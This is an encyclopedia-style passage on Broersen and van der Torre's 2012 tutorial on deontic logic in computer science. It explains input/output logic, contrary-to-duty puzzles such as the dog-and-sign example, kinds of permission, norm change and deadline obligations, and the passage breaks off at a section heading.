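# Broersen and van der Torre's "Ten Problems of Deontic Logic and Normative Reasoning in Computer Science"

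## The lecture notes, their ten questions and their use in teaching

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Georg Henrik von Wright's 1951 paper "Deontic Logic" is usually considered the start of the modern subject. At first, mostly philosophers studied it. Computer scientists took it up later because programs also have to work under rules, such as access policies, contracts and traffic law. "Ten Problems of Deontic Logic and Normative Reasoning in Computer Science" is a 34-page introduction to the field by Jan Broersen and Leon van der Torre, two logicians who work in computer science. They wrote it as notes for a summer-school course, published it in 2012, and organized it around ten questions about getting computers to reason about norms.

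### Norms, obligations and standard deontic logic

A norm is a rule, command or law, such as a library's rule that borrowers return books within two weeks. It directs behaviour and is neither true nor false, although a borrower can call it silly or ignore it. An obligation is what ought to be done in a given situation according to the norms. A statement of an obligation, such as "Anna ought to return this book by Friday", can be true or false, and anyone who knows the library's rules and the date of the loan can check it. If the library exempts its staff and Anna works there, the statement is false.

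Logicians care about the distinction because they usually count an inference as valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. On that account, nothing follows from a norm, yet people regularly draw conclusions from rules. This is Jørgensen's dilemma, which the Danish philosopher Jørgen Jørgensen described in the 1930s. In *A Fundamental Problem of Deontic Logic*, van der Torre and Hansen (2008) put it first in a handout for students.

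Standard deontic logic (SDL) avoids the dilemma, in a sense, by having no norms in it. Its formulas are statements about what is obligatory. It is a modal logic, which means that the truth of a formula in one possible world can depend on what holds in others. The formula $Op$, "it is obligatory that p", is true in a world if p holds in every world that is ideal from its standpoint. Permission is then $\neg O \neg p$ (the opposite is not obligatory) and prohibition is $O \neg p$. To ordinary propositional logic SDL adds one rule, that every theorem is obligatory, and two axioms:

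$$K: \quad O(p \to q) \to (Op \to Oq)$$

$$D: \quad Op \to \neg O \neg p$$

K lets obligations combine. If Anna ought to return the book, and it ought to be the case that if she returns it she signs the register, then she ought to sign the register. D rules out contrary obligations, which amounts to assuming that there is always at least one ideal world.

D causes trouble when two authorities make conflicting demands. Suppose the library tells Anna to return the book on Friday, and her tutor tells her to keep it until Monday's exam. If we write these demands as $Or$ and $O \neg r$, they contradict D, and everything follows from a contradiction. Dropping D removes the contradiction, but the two demands still make everything obligatory. The formula $r \to (\neg r \to q)$ is a theorem, so it is obligatory, and applying K twice leads from $Or$ and $O \neg r$ to $Oq$ for any q.

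The other weakness of SDL is that its models mark some worlds as ideal but don't record the rules that made them so. Input/output logic, which David Makinson and van der Torre introduced in 2000, represents these rules explicitly, taking facts as input and producing obligations as output. Hansen and van der Torre (2008) explain in *The Input/Output Logic Framework* that a normative code is a set of pairs (a, x), where x is obligatory when condition a holds.

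### Where the notes appeared

The course was part of ESSLLI, the European Summer School in Logic, Language and Information, a two-week school where a typical course has five ninety-minute sessions. *Lectures on Logic and Computation* (Bezhanishvili and Goranko, 2012) collects six sets of notes from the school. Springer published it as volume 7388 of Lecture Notes in Computer Science, electronically on 23 June 2012 and in paperback on 2 July. The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *ESSLLI 2010 / 2011*, lists the tutorial at pages 55–88, between a chapter on proof complexity and one on implicit computational complexity.

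It is unclear whether the course was given in 2010 or 2011. The volume draws on two schools, Copenhagen in August 2010 and Ljubljana in August 2011, and its title covers both without showing which chapters came from which. The tutorial's reference list includes a 2011 journal article by Xavier Parent on moral particularism, so Broersen and van der Torre were still working on the text after the Copenhagen school. But they could have given the course in either year, since lecturers often revise their notes for print.

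Springer sells the chapter, and only its abstract and reference list are free. Half of the questions are based on a 2007 paper, which is free on the server of Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre for computer science. Readers can find the technical details of those questions in that paper.

### The list of 2007

*Ten Philosophical Problems in Deontic Logic* (Hansen, Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2007) is a 26-page paper written for a Dagstuhl seminar on normative multiagent systems, which are groups of interacting agents (people, programs or both) under a set of norms. It begins with the question of how to represent norms formally if they have no truth values, which is again Jørgensen's dilemma.

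The next topics are coherence and conflict, which are easy to confuse. Suppose a hospital has a rule that everyone leaves the building when the fire alarm sounds, and another that the anaesthetist stays with a patient who is under. Staff may obey both for years. Is the code incoherent from the day it takes effect, because a situation is possible in which nobody could obey it, or does the problem arise only when the alarm goes off during an operation? Whoever drafts the rules needs a way to test them for coherence in advance. Once the alarm is ringing and the rules conflict, the anaesthetist needs a logic of normative conflicts that gives a usable answer about what she ought to do, whereas in SDL the conflict would imply that she ought to do everything.

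The list then covers contrary-to-duty norms, which apply once another norm has been violated (don't damage the book; if you do, pay for it), and dyadic obligations, written $O(x \mid a)$ and read "x is obligatory given a". In 1969 Bengt Hansson gave these a semantics based on a ranking of worlds: x is obligatory given a if x holds in the best of the worlds where a holds. Hansen and colleagues ask how to define the same operator from a set of norms, without assuming a ranking.

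Permission is one of the problems because it comes in several kinds. A library permits whispering in a weak sense if it has no rule about it, and permits guide dogs in a stronger sense if a rule expressly admits them. Two more problems concern the terms used in rules. A meaning postulate fixes what a term covers, for instance that a bound volume of a journal is a book. A constitutive norm has the form "X counts as Y in context C" and creates an institutional fact. For example, signing a form counts as joining the library, which makes the signer a member with a member's duties. The last two problems are revision, where an authority adds a norm to a code or repeals one, and merging, where two codes must be combined, for instance after two libraries join.

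Hansen and colleagues look at all ten from the viewpoint of input/output logic and use them to argue that "norms, not ideality, should take the central position in deontic semantics". For example, one host might ask a guest for a single present consisting of wine and flowers, while another makes two separate requests, one for wine and one for flowers. The ideal worlds are the same in both cases, since the guest brings wine and flowers. If the wine shop is shut, the second host's guest still ought to bring flowers, but this is much less clear for the first host's guest, since flowers alone do not meet the host's request. Unlike the set of ideal worlds, a list of the norms distinguishes the two cases. The list also shows that the second host can withdraw the request for wine and keep the one for flowers, while the first has only one request to withdraw.

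A defender of possible worlds can distinguish the two hosts with a richer model that also ranks the less-than-ideal worlds, and ranks them differently for each host. But somebody has to choose the rankings, and the obvious way is to look at what each host asked for. The rankings are then derived from the norms, which is roughly what Hansen and colleagues want for dyadic obligations.

### Ten questions for computer science

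Broersen and van der Torre adopt this argument and then explain why it does not suffice for their readers. They write in the abstract that applications in computer science and artificial intelligence require reconciling the input/output representation of norms with representations of agency, time, action, beliefs, intentions, and the concepts of decision theory and game theory. A pair (a, x) does not represent who is to bring x about, by when, or whether that agent is aware that a is the case. They therefore kept five questions and added five new ones.

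| Question in the 2012 tutorial | Nearest problem in the 2007 paper | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| How do obligations differ from norms? | Representing norms that have no truth value | Inferred from the subject |
| How should one reason about contrary-to-duty norms? | Contrary-to-duty obligations | Same topic in both |
| How do norms change? | Revision, probably with merging | Revision is clear; merging is inferred |
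| How do the kinds of permission relate to each other? | Concepts of permission | Same topic in both |
| What do constitutive norms do? | Counts-as conditionals, perhaps with meaning postulates | The former is clear; the latter is inferred |
| What is the role of time? | None | New |
| What is the role of action? | None | New |
| How can norms influence, solve or control games? | None | New |
| How can one deal with compliance? | None | New |
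| How do norms interact with beliefs, knowledge, intentions and desires? | None | New |

The abstract has five questions "taken or derived" from the older list, without a pairing, which is why the last column is there.

Coherence, conflict and dyadic obligation no longer have their own questions in the 2012 notes, and merging and meaning postulates are each at most part of one. These topics may still come up in the text. The reference list includes a paper by Laurence Cholvy and Frédéric Cuppens on conflicting regulations, one on merging security policies and one on the fusion of legal knowledge, so merging and conflict are probably discussed somewhere, most naturally under norm change. The list also includes Hansson's 1969 paper.

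The five new problems are reasonable choices for the audience, but they also reflect Broersen and van der Torre's own research interests. Broersen is an author of a dozen items in the reference list, on deadlines, actions, strategies, knowledge, and an agent architecture in which obligations compete with beliefs, intentions and desires. He and van der Torre had already combined several of these themes in "Reasoning about Norms, Obligations, Time and Agents", which won the best paper award at PRIMA 2007, a conference on multiagent systems. A different pair of lecturers might well have picked privacy policies or legal argument.

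Van der Torre had meanwhile written another list of ten with Boella and Pigozzi. Their 2009 paper, *Normative Systems in Computer Science*, offers guidelines for building normative multiagent systems. It advises builders to distinguish norms from obligations, prohibitions and permissions, the subject of the tutorial's opening question, and to use the paradoxes of deontic logic only as illustrations. It also advises them to consider norms that regulate behaviour together with other kinds of norm and with other social and cognitive concepts from computer science, which is already most of the argument for the 2012 additions.

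### Two later lists

*Deontic Logic*, a 2013 survey chapter by Broersen, Gabbay and five colleagues, including van der Torre, also presents ten issues and is the work most similar to the tutorial. In their abstract, they remark that researchers have mainly studied deontic logic as a list of problems, and they sort theirs into three groups: the nature of norms; conflict, violation and revision; and deontic phenomena in the context of other logical structures. Their list differs from the tutorial's only in that normative conflicts replace compliance.

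The exchange makes some sense. A logician can try to work out with pencil and paper what follows from two clashing norms. Compliance involves monitoring, sanctions and system design as well as logic, so it suits a course for computer scientists better than it suits a survey of a logical field.

Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017) expanded the list to fifteen challenges, emphasized settings with several agents, and gave agency much more space than before. One challenge concerns actions whose outcome the agent does not control. Another is moral luck, where whether an agent did right depends on what somebody else happened to do. The list also includes procrastination, with the example of whether a professor should accept a task that she could do well but would never get round to. Another challenge is how to derive an agent's obligations when that agent cannot assume that the others will obey theirs.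 Games stay on the list. Time and mental attitudes have no entries of their own, though procrastination involves time.

Several of the problems without a heading in the 2012 tutorial return in 2017, among them coherence, conflict, meaning postulates and merging. The tutorial therefore probably left them out to fit new material into ten questions, not because they were considered solved.

Pigozzi and van der Torre keep the thesis too, but extend it slightly. The 2007 paper replaced ideality with norms. They write "norms, not ideality or preference", so the claim also covers the richer models that rank worlds from better to worse.

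### Courses

Broersen and van der Torre wrote this text for an ESSLLI course, the only course that certainly used it. Van der Torre taught other courses on the subject over many years with various colleagues, often through problems, but these are weaker evidence of the text's use than a syllabus listing this chapter would be.

Van der Torre taught one of these courses before the tutorial, an introduction given with Jörg Hansen at ESSLLI in Hamburg in August 2008. Its announcement, ESSLLI's *Deontic logic in computer science* (2008), dates computer scientists' interest in the field to the late 1980s. The handout for the first day, van der Torre and Hansen's *Deontic Logic in Computer Science* (2008), lists as basic literature two collections edited by Risto Hilpinen, from 1971 and 1981, and two handbook chapters, one by Lennart Åqvist and one by José Carmo and Andrew Jones on contrary-to-duty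 reasoning. The second of five parts covered input/output logic, and the third covered Jørgensen's dilemma. Much of the core of the 2007 paper was therefore being taught a year later, and the tutorial grew out of teaching as well as research.

Condoravdi and van der Torre (2016) taught an advanced course at ESSLLI 2016 meant to get logicians and linguists talking to each other about words like "ought". Each day covered a recent development: practical reasoning, the dynamics of norms and obligations, detachment (the step from a conditional norm to an obligation) and interaction between agents. Both the course and the tutorial here cover norm change and games, but they are organized differently.

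In Luxembourg, where van der Torre is a professor, deontic logic is taught under other course titles. *About Me* lists eight courses that he teaches, from game theory to discrete mathematics, and none has deontic logic in its title. One is "Agents 2: multiagent systems", and a course with a similar name, *Intelligent Agents 2*, was a course in deontic logic. In it, Parent, van der Torre and Steen (2018) aimed to introduce students of artificial intelligence to formal methods for normative reasoning, including how to mechanise it, and presented this as a first step towards responsible AI. Lectures in Vienna in 2020 covered "ten challenges" that differ from the ten questions of 2012.

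## Writing norms down and deriving obligations from them

A program that applies rules has to store them, work out what they require in a given situation, and handle violations and changes to the rules. The five questions that Broersen and van der Torre took from philosophy concern these tasks. *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective* (Pigozzi and van der Torre, 2017) treats these questions in formal detail.

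### Norms as pairs

Suppose a house has three rules: there ought to be no dog; if there is a dog, there ought to be a sign; and if there is no dog, there ought to be no sign. Suppose also that there is a dog. Prakken and Sergot devised this example as a variant of a puzzle that Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. In Chisholm's puzzle, a man ought to go and help his neighbours, ought to tell them he is coming if he goes, and ought not to tell them if he doesn't go. He doesn't go. The dog version has no order of events, so adding times to the sentences is not enough to resolve it. Intuitively, the rules are consistent, none is redundant, and the owner should put up a sign.

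Write d for "there is a dog" and s for "there is a sign". The norms G and the facts A are then

$$G = \{(\top, \neg d),\ (d, s),\ (\neg d, \neg s)\}, \qquad A = \{d\}$$

where $\top$ is any tautology, so that the first norm applies in every situation.

Input/output logic avoids Jørgensen's dilemma by representing norms as pairs, which are not formulas, so they have no truth value and cannot be negated or joined with "and". The statement $Ox$, by contrast, is true relative to G and A if x belongs to the output $out(G, A)$. This also gives a precise answer to the tutorial's first question. A norm is an entry in G, while an obligation is computed from G and the facts, so obligations can change when the facts do, even if the norms stay the same.

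The simplest way to compute the output is

$$out_1(G, A) = Cn(G(Cn(A)))$$

where $Cn$ adds all logical consequences. Start from the inside. $Cn(A)$ is everything that follows from the facts, $G(\ldots)$ collects the demands of all norms whose conditions are in that set, and the outer $Cn$ adds whatever follows from those demands. In the example the first two norms apply and the third does not, so the output is "no dog and a sign".

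The outer $Cn$ makes whatever follows logically from an obligation obligatory too. So if you ought to mail a letter, you ought to mail it or burn it. This is Ross's paradox, which logicians usually attribute to the way "or" works in ordinary language.

$out_1$ also does not support reasoning by cases. Suppose another norm requires a sign if there is a bull, and we know only that there is a dog or a bull. Neither "dog" nor "bull" follows from that, so $out_1$ does not yield a sign. A second operation, $out_2$, yields whatever the norms require in all possible cases, which here includes the sign.

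### Factual and deontic detachment

Detachment, the step from a conditional norm to an obligation, comes in two kinds. In factual detachment the norm's condition is a fact: there is a dog, so there ought to be a sign. In deontic detachment the condition is itself obligatory: there ought to be no dog, so there ought to be no sign. $out_1$ and $out_2$ allow only the factual kind. The operation $out_3$ also allows the deontic kind, by treating demands as possible conditions of further norms:

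$$out_3(G, A) = \bigcap \{Cn(G(B)) \mid A \subseteq B = Cn(B) \supseteq G(B)\}$$

B is any logically closed set that contains the facts and also the demands of every norm that it triggers. $out_4$ combines this with reasoning by cases. For the house rules the four operations give these results, leaving out logical consequences:

| Operation | Reasoning by cases | Deontic detachment | Output with no facts | Output if there is a dog |
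|---|---|---|---|---|
| $out_1$ | No | No | No dog | No dog, a sign |
| $out_2$ | Yes | No | No dog | No dog, a sign |
| $out_3$ | No | Yes | No dog, no sign | Every formula |
| $out_4$ | Yes | Yes | No dog, no sign | Every formula |

Logicians disagree about whether deontic detachment is acceptable. Makinson gives one example where it looks right and another, which he credits to Sven Ove Hansson, where it looks wrong. In the first, instructions to authors require 12-point type for a text area of 25 by 15 cm, and 10-point references for 12-point type, so an author with that text area should set the references in 10 points. In the second, John owes Peter $1,000 and so must pay him, and if John pays, Peter must write a receipt. But Peter has no duty to write one until John pays. Makinson thinks chaining works only if the same person bears all the duties and there is no intervening delay, and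 a pair (a, x) includes neither the person nor the time.

There is also no agreed standard for choosing between the operations. Parent and van der Torre found only a few properties for comparing ways to detach obligations, scattered across the literature.

### The dog in standard deontic logic

SDL has no separate store of norms, so we have to turn each rule into a formula. The first rule becomes $O \neg d$. In each conditional rule, the O could go outside or inside the conditional, and Pigozzi and van der Torre show what goes wrong with three combinations.

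- With $O(\neg d \to \neg s)$ and $d \to Os$, the set is inconsistent. The first formula and $O \neg d$ give $O \neg s$ by axiom K, the second formula and the fact d give $Os$, and axiom D rules out having both.
- With $O(\neg d \to \neg s)$ and $O(d \to s)$, the rule about putting up a sign is redundant. It already follows from $O \neg d$, because "if there is a dog, there is a sign" is true in every world without a dog. So is "if there is a dog, there is a brass band".
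- With $\neg d \to O \neg s$ and $d \to Os$, the rule against signs is redundant. It follows from the fact that there is a dog, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true.

A fourth translation makes both conditionals necessary: $\Box(\neg d \to O \neg s)$ and $\Box(d \to Os)$. This set is consistent, has no redundant member, and implies the obligation to put up a sign. But the ideal worlds now contain a sign and no dog, which nobody wanted. SDL divides worlds only into ideal and non-ideal, so it cannot represent a world with a dog and a sign as second-best.

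### Leaving out the violated norm

Storing norms as pairs does not by itself remove the difficulty. With $out_3$, the first norm gives "no dog", which triggers the third norm, and that gives "no sign". The fact that there is a dog triggers the second norm, which gives "a sign". The output contains a contradiction, so every formula follows from it.

Makinson and van der Torre's remedy is to use fewer norms. They take the maximal subsets H of G whose output is consistent with the facts, meaning that adding back any of the omitted norms would destroy the consistency. An obligation is then whatever is in the output of every such H:

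$$out_\cap(G, A) = \bigcap \{out(H, A) \mid H \in maxfamily(G, A, A)\}$$

When there is a dog, no acceptable subset can contain $(\top, \neg d)$, because that norm requires that there be no dog. The other two norms can stay, because the rule against signs is no longer triggered. The only maximal subset is therefore $\{(d, s), (\neg d, \neg s)\}$, and its output is "put up a sign". None of the three norms is redundant, since removing any one of them changes the output in some situation.

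The same method covers conflicts without any violation, but it is less helpful there. In the hospital with the two clashing rules, one maximal subset requires the anaesthetist to leave and another requires her to stay. The two outputs share only tautologies, so the cautious operation gives her no guidance. Another operation, $out_\cup$, collects everything that at least one subset requires, so it returns both instructions. If the hospital ranks patient safety above evacuation, a program can use the ranking to pick a subset, but some duties have no ranking. Sartre's student had to choose between caring for his ailing mother and joining the resistance, and someone who owes the same thing to identical twins but can help only one has two duties of equal weight.

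Leaving out the violated norm also means that the obligation not to have a dog disappears from the output as soon as there is a dog, a problem logicians call drowning. This makes sense if the dog is there permanently, and the definition does treat facts as unalterable. But an owner who could still give the dog away gets no indication that they should. The norm remains in G, though, so a program can still detect the violation by looking for a pair whose condition is true and whose demand is false.

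### Ranking worlds by preference

The rival solution is Bengt Hansson's ranking of worlds, which for the house would be

$$\neg d \wedge \neg s \;>\; \neg d \wedge s \;>\; d \wedge s \;>\; d \wedge \neg s$$

The dyadic obligation $O(s \mid d)$ is true because the best worlds with a dog have a sign. $O(\neg s \mid \neg d)$ and $O \neg d$ are also true, and the three obligations are consistent. One can easily add a third-best arrangement for owners who have a dog and refuse to put up a sign.

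Pigozzi and van der Torre object that this represents the three norms but "has little to say about" the fact that there is a dog. $O(s \mid d)$ is about the best worlds with a dog, and it stays true whether or not there is a dog. The unconditional $Os$ is about the best worlds overall, which have no sign, so it is false. If we add factual detachment to derive $Os$, then $Os$ conflicts with $O \neg s$, which we derive by deontic detachment.

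Defenders of preferences have several replies. One is to read $O(s \mid d)$ as "if $d$ is exactly what we know, $s$ is obligatory", so that a program puts all its information into the condition to find what is obligatory. Another, used by van der Torre and Tan and later by van Benthem, Grossi and Liu, is to treat facts as updates, removing the worlds that a new fact rules out. Once the worlds without a dog are gone, the best remaining ones have a sign, and $Os$ is true. Both replies give the owner usable advice. But the second also suffers from an extreme form of drowning, because every remaining world contains a dog, which makes it obligatory that there is a dog.

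A more recent proposal changes the detachment rule instead. It derives "no dog and no sign" as a single obligation, and derives "a sign" from the fact that there is a dog, but never derives "no sign" by itself. The drawback is that an obligation to do two things no longer implies an obligation to do each of them.

### Whether the problem is still open

Pigozzi and van der Torre report that some deontic logicians doubt contrary-to-duty reasoning is still a challenge, because the literature contains many purported solutions. They agree that it is hard to add anything original, but say that researchers still find new twists.

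In *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (April 2026), Parent defends preference-based semantics against John Horty's criticism about rules with exceptions. In Horty's example, you ought not to eat with your fingers, you ought to put your napkin on your lap, and if you are served asparagus you ought to eat it with your fingers. A guest who is served asparagus should conclude that the napkin rule still applies and the rule against fingers does not. In Hansson's semantics, if you don't eat with your fingers in the best worlds but do in the best asparagus worlds, then the best worlds contain no asparagus. It follows that you ought not to be served asparagus, which is absurd. An existing repair avoids this only by losing the general rule against fingers. Parent cites the 2012 tutorial at this point, in connection with drowning.

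Parent's solution ranks worlds both by how good they are and by how normal they are. Breaking a general rule does not make a world worse if the world complies with a more specific rule that overrides it. To check a general rule, one compares the most normal worlds where people follow it with the most normal worlds where they don't. Asparagus is unusual, so the comparison leaves out worlds where it is served, and the general rule still holds.

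To make this work, Parent needs a test that separates exceptions from contrary-to-duty norms. A more specific norm that conflicts with a general one overrides it only if the specific norm's condition can hold while the general norm is obeyed. In a house that bans dogs, "If the resident is blind, there ought to be a dog" is an exception, since a blind resident could live without a dog. "If there is a dog, there ought to be a dog on a lead" is a contrary-to-duty norm, because its condition already violates the ban.

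The paper also links I/O logic and preference logic. Parent proves that if we leave normality out and rank worlds by which norms they violate, Hansson's operator makes x obligatory given a exactly when x is in the constrained output for input a. For the proof, Parent uses a version of $out_4$ in which facts reappear in the output, and first rewrites each norm so that its condition excludes the cases where another norm overrides it. For Parent's own operator, the paper proves only that whatever the constrained output contains is also obligatory on the preference account. The two approaches can thus give the same answers in a large class of cases, including the dog example. Parent builds both rankings from explicit lists of rules, which helps the norms-first view.

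### Permission

A program can derive one kind of permission from the obligations alone. Something is negatively permitted if its opposite is not in the output:

$$P^{neg}x \quad \text{iff} \quad \neg x \notin out(G, A)$$

Suppose the only norm is "if employed, pay tax". If the program's input includes the fact that a person is employed, the output includes paying tax, so not paying is forbidden. If the input has no facts about her, nothing forbids the combination "employed and pays no tax", so the program treats it as permitted. That answer is misleading for a taxpayer, so the program should collect the relevant facts before answering.

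Explicit permission needs a second list, P, of licences, such as "adults may vote". A static permission is anything that the norms generate together with at most one licence. Unemployed adults may vote, because the licence covers all adults. But the program cannot derive that the unemployed may vote, because their age is not given.

Makinson and van der Torre therefore also define dynamic permission, a form of protection. An act is dynamically permitted if forbidding it would take away something a licence grants. A new norm against voting by the unemployed would stop unemployed adults from using their licence, so the unemployed have a dynamic permission to vote.

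The difference between having no rule against something and explicitly permitting it matters when there are several authorities. Eugenio Bulygin pointed out that if a higher authority permits something, a lower one cannot prohibit it. If a company's central policy permits staff to read a file, a department cannot forbid it, but it could if the central policy had no rule about the file. Other puzzles are less settled. For example, "You may have tea or coffee" normally means that you may choose either, but in SDL a permission for "tea or coffee" does not imply a permission for tea.

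### Rules that define

The house rules don't define "dog". In a real case, a court had to decide whether a ban on dogs applied to a blind person's guide dog. A judge usually can't rewrite a statute but can interpret its terms. Pigozzi and van der Torre model this interpretation by replacing "dog" in the norm with a technical term and adding a separate rule that any dog other than a guide dog falls under that term. The guide dog then doesn't violate the ban, and the ban itself stays as it is.

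Such in-between terms also reduce the number of rules needed. Suppose there are five ways to become the owner of something, and ownership has ten legal consequences. Linking each way directly to each consequence takes 50 rules, but linking them through the term "owner" takes only 15. One long rule could replace all of them by joining the five ways with "or" and the ten consequences with "and", but not if some consequences have their own exceptions or come from different authorities.

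The formula for constitutive norms, "X counts as Y in context C", comes from the philosopher John Searle. Chess, marriage and money exist only because of such rules. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot turned the formula into a logic in 1996. They write $x \Rightarrow_s y$ when x is sufficient to guarantee that institution s creates the state of affairs y. Their connective has three main principles. If x counts as y and x counts as z, then x counts as "y and z". If x counts as z and y counts as z, then "x or y" counts as z. And if x counts as y and y counts as z, then x counts as z.

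Jones and Sergot could not find a counterexample to the third principle and were inclined to accept it, but Artosi, Rotolo and Vida criticize it. Governatori and Rotolo add that counts-as rules can have exceptions, so X may not count as Y even with a rule in place.

In a rule base, the counts-as rules run first. Their output, such as the fact that somebody is a library member, is then input for the norms.

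### Changing the code

Carlos Alchourrón and David Makinson were probably the first to study the logic of changing a legal code, in the early 1980s. They distinguished three operations. A legislature can add a norm, amend the code by adding a norm and removing whatever conflicts with it, or derogate a norm by removing it and enough of the code that the rest no longer implies it. They represented norms as plain propositional formulas, so their method worked equally well for anything else that formulas can represent. With Peter Gärdenfors, they developed it into the AGM theory of belief revision, named after their initials, in which the three operations became expansion, revision and contraction of a set of beliefs.

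Bringing AGM theory back to norms is harder than one might expect. If we replace formulas with pairs of formulas, and logical consequence with an output operation, the six basic AGM postulates for contraction are consistent for some input/output logics but not for others. Audun Stolpe nevertheless gives a complete AGM-style account of derogation for norms in input/output logic, so the theory covers part of norm change.

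It fits less well when a legislature wants to edit a norm rather than delete it. Suppose the owner of the house wants to lift the ban on signs during building works. With deontic detachment, the ban follows from two norms, "no dog" and "if there is no dog, no sign". The owner can restrict the first norm to times without building works, which also allows dogs during the works, or restrict the second in the same way, which allows only signs. Both changes lift the ban during the works, and the owner cannot choose between them by logic alone.

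Combining two codes raises similar difficulties. Methods for merging beliefs often follow the majority or spread the disagreement evenly, but neither aim is a good reason to drop a law. Even finding the conflicts can require outside knowledge. Cholvy and Cuppens describe an organization that must keep secret documents in a safe when nobody is using them, and must burn any document that nobody has used for five years. A program can detect the conflict between these rules only if it is also given the fact that one cannot both keep a document and burn it.

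Lawyers also distinguish two ways of removing a law, and simply deleting it from a set of rules does not capture the difference. Abrogation ends a law but leaves its past effects in place, while annulment cancels those effects too. Suppose a tenant paid a fine in March for having no sign, and the rule requiring signs is removed in June. The tenant can ask for the money back if the rule was annulled, but not if it was abrogated. Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model the difference by revising a set of rules without dates, but could not capture retroactive effects. They then recorded when each norm enters the code and when it can produce legal effects, and kept successive versions of the whole code. This system can represent both kinds of removal, but it is rather complex.

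## Adding time and action

The dates that Governatori and Rotolo attached to norms record when a norm is in the code, but not when someone has to act on it or who has to act. The tutorial's questions about time and action concern these two gaps.

### When an obligation holds and what it is about

An obligation has a validity time, the time when it holds, and a reference time, the time it is about. In an example from Broersen and colleagues, somebody is obliged today to go to the dentist tomorrow. If the dentist cancels the appointment tonight, the obligation stops holding before its reference time. Broersen (2006), in *Strategic Deontic Temporal Logic as a Reduction to ATL, with an Application*, attributes a lot of confusion to conflating the two. For an agent deciding what to do, the validity time is now and the reference time is in the future, since nobody controls the past.

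Temporal logic has an operator F, "at some time in the future", and its position relative to O matters. $FOp$ means that an obligation to do p will arise, while $OFp$ means that there is an obligation now to do p at some time. Broersen argues that an obligation like the second, such as a smoker's obligation to stop some day, is hardly an obligation, because the smoker can always claim he will stop later. An obligation to keep things as they are, such as never smoking in the library, does not have this problem, because the first cigarette there violates it.

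Broersen argues that an obligation to achieve something generally needs a condition by which the agent must have achieved it. He considers the objection that somebody who ought to return a library book "some day" violates that obligation by burning the book, even with no deadline. He accepts the example but replies that a smoker who ought to stop cannot make stopping impossible. He also finds it contrived to read a duty to return a book as merely a duty not to make its return impossible.

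### A bill with a deadline

Suppose Anna receives a bill for 100, due by day 30, and if she hasn't paid by then, she owes 105 by day 45. On day 1 the obligation to pay 100 already holds, and it concerns the period up to day 30. The obligation to pay 105 does not hold yet. The norm behind it is in the contract from the start, but its condition can't be met until day 30.

Dignum, Broersen and colleagues, in *Meeting the Deadline*, write $O_a(\rho \le \delta)$ for agent a's obligation to achieve ρ before δ occurs, where δ can be a date or any other condition. (The tutorial's reference list has a companion paper by the same four, Broersen, Dignum and colleagues (2004), *Designing a Deontic Logic of Deadlines*.) In the simpler of their two definitions, the obligation holds if the following is true of every possible future σ and every moment j in it:

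$$\text{if } \sigma_j \models \delta \text{ and } \sigma_i \models \neg E_a\rho \text{ for all } i<j, \text{ then } \sigma_j \models Viol(a)$$

$E_a\rho$ means that $a$ sees to it that $\rho$, which takes one time step. If the deadline arrives and $a$ has not acted, a violation occurs then. If Anna pays nothing, her violation occurs on day 30, even if she spent all her money on day 12. Dignum and colleagues note that a model with continuous time could register the violation as soon as paying on time becomes impossible.

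Whether Anna still owes the 100 on day 31 depends on whether her obligation lapses or persists after the deadline. An obligation to submit a conference paper lapses, since a late submission has no effect, while an obligation to pay a traffic fine persists. Either choice can work for the bill, but the second norm has to match it. If the obligation to pay 100 lapses, an obligation to pay 105 can replace it. If it persists, the second norm should require only the extra 5, or a program will calculate that Anna owes 205. The choice also matters if she pays exactly 100 on day 35. If the original obligation persisted, she has now met it and owes 5. If it lapsed, she has not met any obligation, unless the contract also has a rule for part payments. The later obligation should persist after day 45. Otherwise, if Anna still hasn't paid anything, from day 46 she owes nothing if the first obligation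 lapsed, and only the original 100 if it persisted.

Dignum and colleagues' simple definition produces obligations that persist, but it also obliges people to do whatever they are going to do anyway. If Anna gives to charity before day 30 in every possible future, the definition makes this an obligation, because it requires a violation only if she fails to give in time, and she never does.

Their stricter definition therefore requires a violation exactly when the agent fails to act in time. The deadline must arrive, with no violation before it, and any violation that follows lasts for ever. Obligations defined this way lapse at the deadline. The charity problem becomes rarer but remains, since a donor who gives in every possible future and never violates anything still satisfies the definition.

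A permanent violation is also unsuitable, because Anna can make up for being late by paying 105. Dignum and colleagues suggest dropping the permanence and adding an axiom that turns each violation into a new obligation, as a sanction. They would also like to label each violation with the obligation it breaches, because someone who pays rent every month has a new obligation each time. But if the labels are unrelated, a program can no longer detect that an obligation to pay a conference fee clashes with a later ban on paying it.

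The operator $E_a$ makes the obligation personal. If a co-author writes the introduction you promised, you have not met your obligation. Creditors usually don't care who pays, so for a bill it would be better to require only that the money arrive.

### What dates do for contrary-to-duty norms

Pigozzi and van der Torre use the following case to show how explicit time can dissolve a contrary-to-duty paradox. Smith ought not to rob Jones. If he does, he ought to be punished, and if he doesn't, he ought not to be punished. Suppose the robbery would be on Monday and the punishment on Tuesday. On Sunday it is still open what Smith will do, so by deontic detachment he ought not to be punished on Tuesday. Once he has robbed Jones, by factual detachment he ought to be punished on Tuesday. The two obligations have the same reference time and contradict each other, but the first stops holding when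 the second starts.

No such handover is possible in the example of the dog and the sign, because the violation and the remedy hold at the same time. If we add "on Tuesday" to every sentence, we get the same problem for Tuesday.

Chisholm's own story is more awkward than the robbery, because the man should tell his neighbours before he goes. He therefore has to decide whether to tell them when he has not yet failed to go. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* has a similar case where everything is judged on Monday. You ought to keep a promise on Friday, you ought to apologise on Saturday if you don't, and it is already true on Monday that you won't keep it. A program needs a policy for such predicted violations. It could derive the obligation to apologise only when it is too late to keep the promise. This works for the apology, but in Chisholm's case it means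 that the man ought to announce a visit he is not going to make.

Broersen (2006) defines an operator for obligations about the order of events. For example, Dutch drivers must signal before they turn, or risk a fine. Agents have such an obligation if they have no strategy for reaching the later event (turning) while avoiding both the earlier one (signalling) and the penalty. A driver can avoid having to signal by going straight on. The obligation becomes a deadline only when the agents cannot prevent the later event, as Anna cannot prevent day 30. When Broersen applies the operator to Chisholm's story, the man's choice becomes one between penalties, which requires a ranking that the logic does not contain. *The Temporal Analysis of Chisholm's Paradox* (van der Torre and Tan, 1998) combines time with preferences.

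### Actions with names

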